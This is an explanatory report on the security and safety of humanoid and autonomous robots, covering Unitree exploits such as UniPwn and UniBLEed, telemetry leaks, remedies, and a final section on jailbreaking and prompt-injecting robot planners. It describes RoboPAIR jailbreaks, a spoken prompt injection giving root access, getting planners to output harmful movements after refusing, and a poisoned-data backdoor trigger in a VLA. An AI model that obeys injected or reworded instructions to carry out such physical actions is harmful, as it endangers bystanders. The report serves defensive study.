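# Humanoid and Autonomous Robots in Safety-Critical Settings: Hacking, Faulty Training Data and Safety Assessment

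## How these robots sense, decide and move

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs, though some models have a wheeled base instead of legs. Humanoids are one kind of autonomous robot, as are driverless cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and four-legged inspection robots. In all of them, software turns sensor readings into movement without a person directing each motion. When that software is an AI system, researchers call this embodied AI.

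Most industrial robots are still fixed machines that repeat a single job. Many newer ones run on neural networks that learn movements from examples, and they exchange data with phones, company servers and other robots. Manufacturers are bringing these newer robots onto roads and into factories, hospitals and police operations. These settings are safety-critical, meaning that a malfunction can injure or kill. An intruder may take control of a robot over its wireless link, a spoken phrase or printed sign may redirect it, and bad training examples may teach it a harmful motion. A robot as heavy as an adult may also fall on someone. Assessing these risks requires both machine safety and computer security, two fields that developed largely separately.

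### From a request to a movement

When someone in a kitchen asks a humanoid to "bring me the cup", a microphone picks up the words and speech software turns them into text. Cameras in the head, and in the palms of some robots, supply images. Sensors in the joints and body measure angles, speeds and tilt, which engineers collectively call proprioception. Some hands also have touch sensors. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, from the US company Figure, the fingertips of the Figure 03 robot register forces as small as three grams.

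The text goes to a task planner, often a large language model, which breaks the request into steps such as walking to the counter, grasping the cup and carrying it back. The planner moves nothing itself. Each step goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint state, and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, describe it as a policy. In slightly simplified notation:

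π(A | I, ℓ, q), with A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here I stands for the current camera images, ℓ for the instruction, q for the joint state, and A for a "chunk" of n future actions that the robot carries out in order. Chunks allow a network that runs only a few times a second to control a robot that needs commands tens of times a second. Most VLAs receive only current inputs, so a child who walked behind the counter two seconds ago is absent from the input unless another component keeps a memory.

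Designs differ in where the planner ends and the VLA begins. In a hierarchical design, the planner gives the VLA something a person can read, such as a written subtask or a path drawn on the camera image. A dual-system design couples a slow vision-language model to a fast action network and passes only numbers between them. Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, works this way, compressing the request and the scene into a single vector. Before the robot acts, an engineer can check a written subtask much more easily than a vector. Helix also estimates how far the task has progressed, so even the signal that the task is finished comes from a trained network.

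The VLA outputs a desired motion, which a walking robot may not be able to perform. *HWAM* (2026), a study of humanoid control, treats each action as a reference for a lower-level controller to adapt, without assuming that the body can follow it point by point. This lower-level controller is called the whole-body or balance controller. In *HEX* (2026), another humanoid system, the VLA directly sets the movements of the arms and hands, while a faster controller moves the lower body and keeps the robot upright. As the arm stretches towards the cup, the robot's weight shifts forward, and the controller has to lean the torso back or move a foot.

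At the bottom of the chain sits a short piece of conventional control code for each joint. Its usual form is proportional-derivative (PD) control, which computes the motor's torque τ from the target angle q*, the measured angle q and the joint's speed v:

τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd·v

The constants Kp and Kd set how stiff and how damped the joint is, much as in a car's suspension. The formula has no term for what might be blocking the joint. If someone's hand is in the way, the gap between the target and measured angles grows, and the torque grows with it until a limit elsewhere in the software or in the motor itself stops the increase.

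The stages run at different speeds. Helix runs its slow model 7 to 9 times a second (7–9 Hz) and its fast network at 200 Hz, and Helix 02 adds a balance controller at 1,000 Hz. In *RAPID* (2026), a study of humanoid manipulation, the whole-body controller sets joint targets at 50 Hz and a PD controller turns them into torques at 1,000 Hz. At Helix's rates, the robot sends more than twenty arm commands between goal updates. This arrangement keeps motion smooth, but a robot can also stay balanced while pursuing a mistaken goal.

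### What each stage learns from

The upper stages learn mostly from internet data. Helix's slow model started as an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. That model had already learned from web text and images what a cup looks like and what "bring" means, but not how to move an arm.

These robots learn from demonstrations. A human operator steers the robot through a task, typically with a headset, gloves or a second arm, while software records the images, instruction and movements as one episode. Figure collected about 500 hours of such data for Helix. Another AI model generated the instructions by inferring from each clip what command would have produced the behaviour, so its errors would become errors in the training data. For other models, Kadam and Parsa cite about 10,000 hours of operator-driven data for the VLA π₀, 23,000 episodes from community contributors for the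 small open model SmolVLA, and 20,000 hours of first-person human video for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

Human video is inexpensive and helps train robots. In *WB-WAM*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing household tasks and converted their motions to fit the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. A model trained on these recordings and then on 30 robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 73.8% of trials on four tasks, compared with 65.0% after training with 100 robot demonstrations and no such recordings. The conversion produces plausible poses but, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish that the physical robot will stay stable in them, which matters for safety.

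Balance controllers learn largely in simulation, where falls do no damage. Figure trained Helix 02's controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, and varied the simulated conditions so that it would also work on real robots. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. Reviewers can read code line by line, but they have to judge a network of 10 million parameters mainly by its behaviour. Figure's public evidence of this is a four-minute video of a robot emptying and loading a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so benchmark scores are not a full substitute for those figures.

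Much of the robot's software is still conventionally programmed: the joint controllers, motor and sensor drivers, battery management, wireless services, updater, and the programs that start and supervise the others. Ordinary software flaws therefore still matter in a robot whose movements come from a neural network.

### Links to the outside

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1 and examined its software. He describes a robot as a network of networks, in which many small programs pass data from sensors to computers to motors and back. The messages travel through middleware, for which the G1 uses two common open systems, ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System) and DDS (Data Distribution Service). A camera program, for example, publishes images under a named topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. This lets developers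 add or swap parts easily, but without authentication, a program cannot distinguish a movement command sent by the robot's own planner from one sent by an outsider on the same network.

Other links connect the robot to outside devices and servers. A new robot has no keyboard, so the owner commonly uses a phone app to send it the Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The app may later serve as a remote control. The robot then uses Wi-Fi to connect to its maker's cloud servers, which can deliver software updates, collect data on the robot's condition and let a remote operator intervene. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 maintained persistent connections to outside servers and sent them audio, visual, spatial and motor data without the user's explicit consent.

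Some robots depend on these links more than others. Helix runs entirely on computers inside the robot. According to Kadam and Parsa, Google's Gemini Robotics keeps its large vision-language component in the cloud and a smaller action decoder on the robot, so part of the decision about the cup happens in a data centre. The wireless links are only some of the points where a humanoid can be attacked, and researchers have proposed a seven-layer model to classify these points.

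### Safety, security and four causes of harm

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause. Security is protection against deliberate interference. A robot can be secure but unsafe, for example if its encryption is flawless but it trips over a rug. It can also leak its camera images to a stranger, which is a security breach even if the robot never touches anyone. An intruder who can move the motors threatens both safety and security. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm at head height, and it can be present even when every part works. A failure is the loss of a part's ability to do its job.

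Harm can start in four ways:

- Intrusion: someone gains access to the robot's computers, app or cloud account and issues commands or changes software.
- Misleading input: the software is intact, but speech, text or an image in front of the robot leads it to do the wrong thing.
- Faulty data: the training examples were malicious, wrong or unrepresentative, and the robot learned from them.
- Physical or control failure: a motor, sensor, battery or balance controller fails, or the robot meets a floor or a load it cannot handle.

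A software patch can shut out an intruder without correcting faulty behavior learned in training. Cutting the power is the last resort, but a robot that needs its motors to stay upright may fall.

The causes can also combine. In a laboratory experiment, Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three doctored episodes to 320 clean ones and trained a small VLA on them to control a table-top arm. Whenever a chosen word appeared in the instruction, the arm abandoned its task and held one fixed position. The faulty data created the behaviour, and a word in the instruction triggered it. If a humanoid with the same flaw locked its arms while carrying a full cup across a kitchen, the sudden stop would disturb its balance and could make it fall. An intruder with access to the maker's cloud might send the word to many robots at once. Bühler and Schutera tested only the arm, so the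 fall and the mass trigger are conjecture, but each step uses a part of the chain that real humanoids have.

### Where the robots work in late 2026

The number of humanoids is growing quickly from a low base. The market research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The third quarter added over 16,000, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Conventional robots still far outnumber humanoids. China produced 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

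These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide (Smart Analytics Global) to more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone (a Chinese industry alliance). The firms disagree even more about what the robots do. Counterpoint assigns over 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a similar pattern from IDC, with about 69% going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. But Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture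 97% Share*, though its "commercial" category may well include paid performances and reception work. By Counterpoint's breakdown, only about 4,000 of the robots shipped in those six months went to factories and warehouses.

Some of those do regular production work. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding over 11 months. ifeng's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts, or roughly 72 parts an hour. Figure 03 arrived there in June 2026 to sort parts for assembly. In China, robots from the manufacturer AgiBot separate good products from defective ones on a factory line. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. The performance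 figures in both cases appear to come from the manufacturers. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, another Chinese maker, as calling humanoids in Chinese factories "only half as efficient as humans".

Many other factory projects are pilots or plans. HumanoidMegaHub's autumn 2026 headlines include a trial at Audi and a test of a robot inspector on a Swiss aircraft assembly line. The farm-equipment maker AGCO has signed a commercial deal for Digit, a humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, but the robots will not start work in Kansas until 2027.

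Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Safety is harder to ensure there than in a factory, which can train its staff and mark off a work area, because a shop's customers may include children and people who have never seen such a machine.

There is much less evidence for hospitals. Mayoral-Vilches listed patient care, rehabilitation and surgical support among the fields with limited humanoid trials in 2025, and Counterpoint's 2026 breakdown has no separate hospital category. Police and armed forces have long used remotely operated robots for bomb disposal, but most of these run on tracks or wheels. Military humanoids are newer. HumanoidMegaHub ran headlines for early December 2026 about Digit joining the Air Force and about a Chinese military humanoid, but these are not yet evidence of routine service.

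Road vehicles are the autonomous machines furthest into daily use, with driverless taxis carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Their technology overlaps with that of humanoids. Kadam and Parsa describe a navigation model, NavFoM, that covers four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars.

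## Taking over a robot through its wireless links, cloud and onboard computer

Most robot takeovers follow the same path. An attacker finds an entry point, such as the Bluetooth link used for setup, the phone app, the maker's cloud or a socket on the robot's body. The program that handles requests there accepts one without properly checking who sent it. The attacker then uses another flaw to run commands on the onboard computer. If those commands run with root access (complete control of the operating system), the attacker can read the cameras and microphones and change the programs that drive the motors.

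Most of the flaws along this path are old ones from ordinary computing. Some programs lack authentication, so they don't check a user's identity. Others lack authorization, so they check that a person has an account but not whether the account covers this robot. In a command injection, a program inserts text from a form into a system command, and the computer runs whatever the text contains. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring data that controls what the program does next.

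Surve and colleagues drew on 89 studies for their seven-layer model of humanoid attack points. Mayoral-Vilches objects that most of these studies examined isolated weaknesses, such as blinding a camera, and argues that researchers need to take real products apart. So far they have mostly taken apart Unitree's robots because these are available and affordable, as he explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Unitree's long list of known flaws therefore doesn't prove that its robots are less secure than models nobody has examined.

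### UniPwn: one key for every robot

UniPwn is a set of flaws in the Bluetooth link used to connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published it on 20 September 2025. As far as IEEE Spectrum knew, it was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

Unitree encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but every robot used the same key, and Makris had already posted it online in July. To prove its identity, a phone only had to encrypt one fixed word with that key, so anyone with the key could pass the check. The robot then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password it received into a system command without checking them, and ran the command as root. An attacker within Bluetooth range could therefore send commands in place of the password, and the robot would run them.

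The flaws affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the R1. One mistake could affect so many models because they all run firmware from a single codebase, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The shared key also made UniPwn wormable, meaning a compromised robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. In *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), AHA!, a security group that assigns CVE identifiers, imagined an attacker seizing a robot during a hostage situation or a bomb disposal and walking it towards others. British police in Nottinghamshire were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force had ignored his attempts to warn it. There is less evidence that the attack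 can spread between robots. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only rebooted a robot, and neither AHA! nor IEEE Spectrum describes a test in which one robot infected another.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, then stopped answering. Nine days after publication, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the command injection. INCIBE's entry, last revised in January 2026, lists G1 and H1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 as affected. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-35027* notes that the US National Vulnerability Database entry links to no advisory from Unitree. These records do not show which later version, if any, fixed UniPwn.

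### UniBLEed: a separate key, given to the wrong people

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining the G1 and published UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. He found two ways to get root access to the robot's Locomotion PC, the computer that controls its walking.

An attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth. On the firmware Laflamme examined, a phone needed a key belonging to the individual robot, an improvement on UniPwn's shared key. However, the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of this key without Bluetooth pairing. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the copy, but *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup functions, where a script again failed to screen the text it received and a buffer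 overflow led to root access.

An attacker on the G1's local network could exploit CVE-2026-76639 without using Bluetooth. The robot's chatbot service accepts uploaded files but did not properly check their names, so the attacker could use a misleading name to place a file in a folder whose contents another program would run as root. In his demonstration, Laflamme also used this flaw to learn where a program sat in memory, which made the Bluetooth attack reliable.

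| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
| Robots | Go2, B2, G1, H1, R1 | G1 EDU; other models unconfirmed |
| Firmware | AHA! tested G1 versions up to 1.4.4 and Go2 versions up to 1.1.8 | G1 EDU through 1.5.2 |
| What an attacker needed | Bluetooth range and the shared key | Bluetooth range and any Unitree account, or access to the robot's local network |
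| Published test | Reboot of a robot | Root access, and spread between two robots in one room |
| Unitree's response | Stopped answering, then promised updates | Closed the gap in its cloud and paid $5,000 |
| Last known status | Updates available in early October 2025 did not fix it | Cloud route closed to non-owners; no confirmed fixed firmware |

Sources differ on which robots UniBLEed affects. Laflamme's title, reproduced in Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range. The official records, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), name only the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes any effect beyond the G1 EDU as unconfirmed.

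The test did not establish the claim that UniBLEed can spread "indefinitely". With two robots in one room, Laflamme could show one compromising the other, but not the second compromising a third, or how quickly an infection would spread through a warehouse. The spread also depended on Unitree's cloud, which had to decrypt each new robot's individual key. Unitree added an ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026, and The Hacker News reports that this broke the attack chain Laflamme had demonstrated. UniPwn did not need the cloud, so Unitree could not have stopped it with a similar server-side change.

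The fix is still partial. Someone whose account is bound to the target robot can obtain its key, and anyone who already has a key can keep using it. The buffer overflow and the unpaired Bluetooth access are in the firmware, which takes longer to repair. On 28 August, The Hacker News could find no Unitree guidance naming a fixed version. Unitree treated Laflamme better than it had treated Makris and Finisterre. According to Laflamme's timeline, which Paganini quotes, the company paid $4,000 for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the chatbot route on 6 August. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal.

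### What a G1 sends to outside servers

A robot's data can reach strangers through an intruder, but the maker's own software may also send it out. For his 2025 teardown of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches copied the robot's file system, analysed the programs on it and monitored the robot's network traffic while it ran. He summarized the results in the brief with Makris and Finisterre. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company that benefits when people worry about insecure robots, and the brief recommends defences built on CAI, an AI security tool the company develops. The measurements may still be sound, but in places the brief's wording is stronger than they support.

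Unitree encrypts the G1's configuration files with a two-layer scheme called FMX. The outer layer uses Blowfish, an established cipher, with a 128-bit key, whose 2¹²⁸ possible values are too many to try. But every G1 that researchers checked had the same key, so anyone who takes one robot apart and extracts it can decrypt the outer layer on the others. The cipher also runs in a mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, which leaves patterns visible.

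The inner layer disguises the data with numbers from a simple generator of the form

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod 2³²

where a and c are fixed. Anyone who knows one value of X can calculate all the later ones, and there are only about 4.3 billion possible starting values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The researchers worked out the formula but not fully how the robot chooses its starting value, so they broke the outer layer completely and the inner one only in part.

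The brief nevertheless calls the G1's security the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot. Its comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although the text reports fixed keys for both Bluetooth and FMX. The favorable assessment may mostly reflect weak security in other commercial robots.

On 9 September 2025, the researchers recorded ten minutes of the robot's outgoing data. Every five minutes, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes with the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services. The evidence that it also sent the audio and visual data mentioned in the full teardown is weaker. In the body of the brief, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report finding programs that could capture and stream sound and video, but write that their limited inspection could not confirm that either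 left the robot.

A 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes averages about 0.12 kilobits a second, but they measured about 1,030 kilobits a second going to the main server, more than 8,000 times as much. The measured rate may have been a short peak, or the robot may have been sending something else. A longer recording of the decrypted traffic could show which explanation is right.

Unitree disputes that it collects private data. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), the company replied that its robots work offline by default and, once a user authorizes a connection, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The five-minute reports roughly fit that description, although many owners would not expect "health status" to include the torque in every joint. The offline default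 may also matter little. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from the Czech university institute CIIRC, notes that Unitree's own documentation shows the G1 relying on network communication and remote management in real use.

The leak over the local network is more certain. Programs inside the G1 exchange sound, video and distance measurements without encryption, so a device on the same network segment can read them.

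### The same weaknesses in other links and other robots

In December 2025, three researchers from the security company Darknavy showed further ways to hack Unitree's humanoids at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. One was through the G1's handheld radio remote. According to heise online's *39C3*, the remote's signal was unencrypted and protected only by a two-byte identifier, which has 65,536 possible values. In a recorded demonstration, the team steered a G1 without its pairing password. Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware could fix this flaw, so robots already sold will remain vulnerable.

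The researchers also got root access through prompt injection, by speaking a sentence to the robot's AI assistant. On its own, this requires someone near the robot. Qu says in *Skynet Starter Kit* that combining it with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service gave complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker. That attack reaches further than UniPwn or UniBLEed, which both start within a few dozen metres of the robot or on its network. It is unclear how many robots this covers. The team told the audience that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's count of about 16,000 humanoid installations of all makes in 2025.

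An earlier security problem with Unitree's cloud links involved its older four-legged robot, the Go1, which contained a remote-access tunnel run by an outside provider. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports Unitree's statement that hackers had illegally obtained the tunnel's management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. If so, this was a real attack on customers' robots, not only a laboratory demonstration. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the tunnel intentional. Unitree said that its newer models were unaffected.

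Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. Three CVEs published in 2025 concern the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that the US company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. The most serious is a control link without authentication, which would let an outsider imitate the operator's tablet. In 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws, named JekyllBot:5, in the server that directs Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and supplies around hospitals. An intruder on the network could have steered the robots without a password. Aethon released patches.

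### How much skill an attacker needs

Laflamme needed three months for UniBLEed, and the Darknavy team needed two weeks just to decode one protected part of the G1's control software. In the March 2026 study *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, including Laflamme, tested how far AI agents can shorten such work.

The researchers gave the CAI agent a product's name but no technical documents. A person supervised while the agent searched for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where possible. It found 38 flaws in three consumer robots: 9 in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorized frame that helps the wearer walk) and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 of the flaws high or critical in severity.

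The lawnmower had the widest exposure. Anyone on its local network could get root access without a password, and its files contained login details that Hookii used for its whole fleet. The agent could use these and a default administrator password on the company's message server to list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them. The mower's weakness was much the same as UniPwn's, except that the mower's could be exploited over the internet.

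The researchers conclude that anyone with a good AI tool can now do in hours what used to take specialists months. Their evidence for "months" is weak, because an independent, human-led team examined the same exoskeleton and reached similar results in about five hours. The study's times are also approximate. The people who guided the agent were security professionals, and nobody tested whether a novice could have got as far.

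An agent that started with only a product name worked out unfamiliar radio commands, phone apps and cloud services, which used to require someone who knew robots. All three products lacked basic authentication, so the study shows less about how agents would fare against a well-protected machine. But it does show that agents weaken one defence manufacturers rely on, obscurity. Unitree removed the markings from its radio chip and hid parts of the G1's control code behind a custom set of about 80 instructions. Such measures make an attack take longer, which deters attackers less when an agent does the work.

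### From root access to injury

In a few of these cases, researchers have made the robot move dangerously. At the Hamburg congress, the Darknavy team played a recording of a G1 that punched a test dummy when it heard a code word. They had first altered the robot's firmware, so the demonstration shows what a compromised G1 can do more than how easily a stranger could compromise one. In a second demonstration, which was closer to a real attack, Shipei Qu of Darknavy took about a minute to take control of a Unitree humanoid, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the outlet's reporter, swinging its fist.

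Physical harm from the other flaws remains an inference. Laflamme says a UniBLEed attacker could disable collision detection, and warns that a robot of roughly 90 pounds (41 kg) could run into a child. UniPwn's published test rebooted the robot. A reboot might be dangerous in a walking humanoid if it interrupts the balance controller, although neither disclosure reports a fall. The CAI study confirmed that outsiders could operate the window cleaner's motors and make it move, but did not test whether they could switch off the suction while the machine hung on a window. In the exoskeleton's code, the researchers found a possible error that might reverse a motor setting, but they had no working attack.

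Whether root access leads to injury depends largely on where the robot's limits are enforced. An intruder who controls the onboard computer may be able to change the target angle q* and the stiffness Kp in each joint's PD formula, and so command a sudden, forceful movement. The joint's torque is still capped at a maximum, τmax. If τmax is stored in a file on the same computer, the intruder can raise it. If it is set in a separate motor controller, it stays in force unless the intruder can also replace that controller's software. A limit imposed by the motor's windings or a fuse applies regardless of the software.

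A separate chip therefore helps only to the extent that it is itself protected. The Hypershell exoskeleton has two motor controllers separate from its main board, but its updates carry only a checksum. A checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop deliberate changes, because anyone who alters an update can calculate a new checksum.

A robot can still do a lot of harm within its hardware limits. A humanoid's legs need enough torque to carry its weight and catch it when it stumbles, so a limit that allows walking also allows the robot to charge at someone. A speed or force limit suited to contact with people would have to be much lower, and the robot would have to detect when people are near. An intruder can usually gain access to the sensors and programs it uses to do this.

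An intruder's software can also ignore the stop button if the button's signal passes through the compromised computer. In Yicai Global's demonstration, the operator's controller no longer had any effect. A switch that physically disconnects the motors would still work, but the robot might fall.

None of these demonstrations injured anyone. Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted humanoids. Researchers have shown on their own robots that an attacker can get in through a wireless link and make the robot move violently, but these disclosures include no case of anyone using such an attack against people.

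### Remedies

The most valuable defense against mass attacks is a separate key for each robot. It would have kept UniPwn from spreading so easily and limited the Hookii login to a single mower. UniBLEed shows that separate keys are not enough if the maker's cloud sends one to the wrong person, so the cloud must also check ownership. This check is inexpensive because the company can protect every connected customer at once by changing its own server.

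Programs should also treat any text from outside as data, never as part of a command, and should run with the fewest rights they need. AHA! points out that better authentication alone would not have fully fixed UniPwn, because any legitimate user could still have gained root access through the Wi-Fi form.

Updates need a digital signature. Unitree encrypts its update files, but the values needed to make the key are in the update software itself, as Makris found and AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes. The same key encrypts and decrypts a file, so anyone who extracts it can produce an update that the robot accepts as Unitree's. With a digital signature, the maker signs each update using a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks it using a public key that cannot create new signatures. AHA! believes that the flaw affects all of Unitree's current models. In February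 2026 it knew of no public method for delivering an altered update to a robot without the owner's knowledge, but an attacker with root access from another flaw might be able to do so.

Programs that users write need the same check. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510* describes how the Go2 runs small programs from its Android app as root without checking whether someone has altered them. An attacker needs access to the phone, so the risk is smaller than with UniPwn, but in both cases the robot accepts input without properly checking it.

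Strict signature checks on updates would make it harder for owners to repair a robot that its maker neglects, unless the maker lets them approve their own changes. Mayoral-Vilches says of Unitree's robots that "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," and advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

Messages between programs inside the robot also need authentication, which a set of tools called SROS2 adds to ROS 2. Other researchers have found flaws in the design of these tools and shown that someone who steals the stored keys can take control of an autonomous vehicle, so a manufacturer still has to protect the keys.

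The quickest measure for robots already in use is to isolate each one on a network that holds only the robot and its control station. This would keep outsiders from using the chatbot route in UniBLEed and stop data from reaching distant servers, but it would not prevent attacks through Bluetooth or the G1's radio remote. SentinelOne advises switching off the Bluetooth setup function when it is not in use, "if the firmware permits", and keeping robots away from places where strangers can come within range. A shop or a theme park can hardly keep strangers that far away. Isolation also cuts off the maker's updates, including security fixes, and does not work for robots that need a cloud model to decide what to do.

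Manufacturers learn of many flaws only if outsiders are willing to report them. AHA! did not tell Unitree about the update flaw before publishing it, citing the company's past hostility. Three months later, in May 2026, Laflamme discovered the gap in Unitree's cloud and reported it, and the company had started to close it by July. In September, AgiBot, another large Chinese maker, released its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), which invites reports on its humanoids and other robots and promises to coordinate publication.

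Before signing a contract, buyers can ask for such a policy and for a commitment to name the firmware version that fixes each CVE. The security company Recorded Future (2026) also recommends a plan to keep work going if an entire fleet has to come offline. A wormable flaw makes that plan necessary because a factory that finds one compromised robot may have to switch off all the others until it has checked them.

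## Misleading a robot through speech, text and images

Someone who cannot break into a robot's computer may still be able to redirect the robot by talking to it or putting something in front of its camera. Conventional software receives commands and measurements through separate functions, but a robot's language model takes in the owner's request, a stranger's remark and the words on a poster together. Only the model's training determines which of them it follows.

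There are three kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the person giving the commands rewords a harmful request until the language model stops refusing it. In a prompt injection, an outsider supplies the instruction, for example through a loudspeaker or a printed sign. An adversarial pattern is an image or object that contains no instruction but is designed, usually by computer, to make a vision model or VLA make errors.

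### Talking a planner out of its refusals

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, introduced RoboPAIR, the first jailbreaking program built for robots. One language model writes a request, the robot's planner answers, and a second model scores how harmful the answer is. A third checks that the answer uses only functions the robot has. The first model then uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds. The function check is needed because the robot cannot execute invented commands. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, calls this requirement policy executability and treats it as the main difficulty in attacking a robot rather than a chatbot.

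The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each of three systems and tried every method five times per action. The actions included hitting a pedestrian, blocking an emergency exit and finding the most harmful place for a bomb.

| System | Attacker's access | Direct request | Same act with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving language model from Nvidia | Everything, including the model's weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
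| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The planner and its standing instructions, but not the motor control | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog using GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

These successes are not equally serious. Dolphins only wrote driving plans for short video clips and did not control a car. The Go2 did carry out its commands, but in the bomb test it only walked forward a metre and sat down, with no bomb involved. The experiment shows only that the planner's refusals were easy to get around.

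The Go2's language model could call a function that switches off obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues got the model to call it, and the robot would then walk into anything in its path.

### Why a model refuses in words and complies in action

The simplest method in the table worked almost as well as RoboPAIR. After the planner refused a harmful request, the researchers asked for the movements alone, and it usually complied. Harmful text tends to be recognizable from the words alone, but whether a movement is harmful depends on the surroundings. Walking forward is safe in an empty corridor but dangerous if a child is standing there. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports the same weakness in other models, which rated theft, poisoning and sabotage as acceptable tasks when the request described the actions without naming the crime.

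The format of the answer may also affect whether a model refuses. Refusal training mostly uses ordinary conversation, whereas a planner typically returns structured commands for software to read. *BadRobot* (2024) describes replies whose spoken part is safe but whose action part contains the harmful command. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for medical robots, draws on earlier research to suggest that command formats themselves weaken refusals. If so, free-text tests underestimate the risk.

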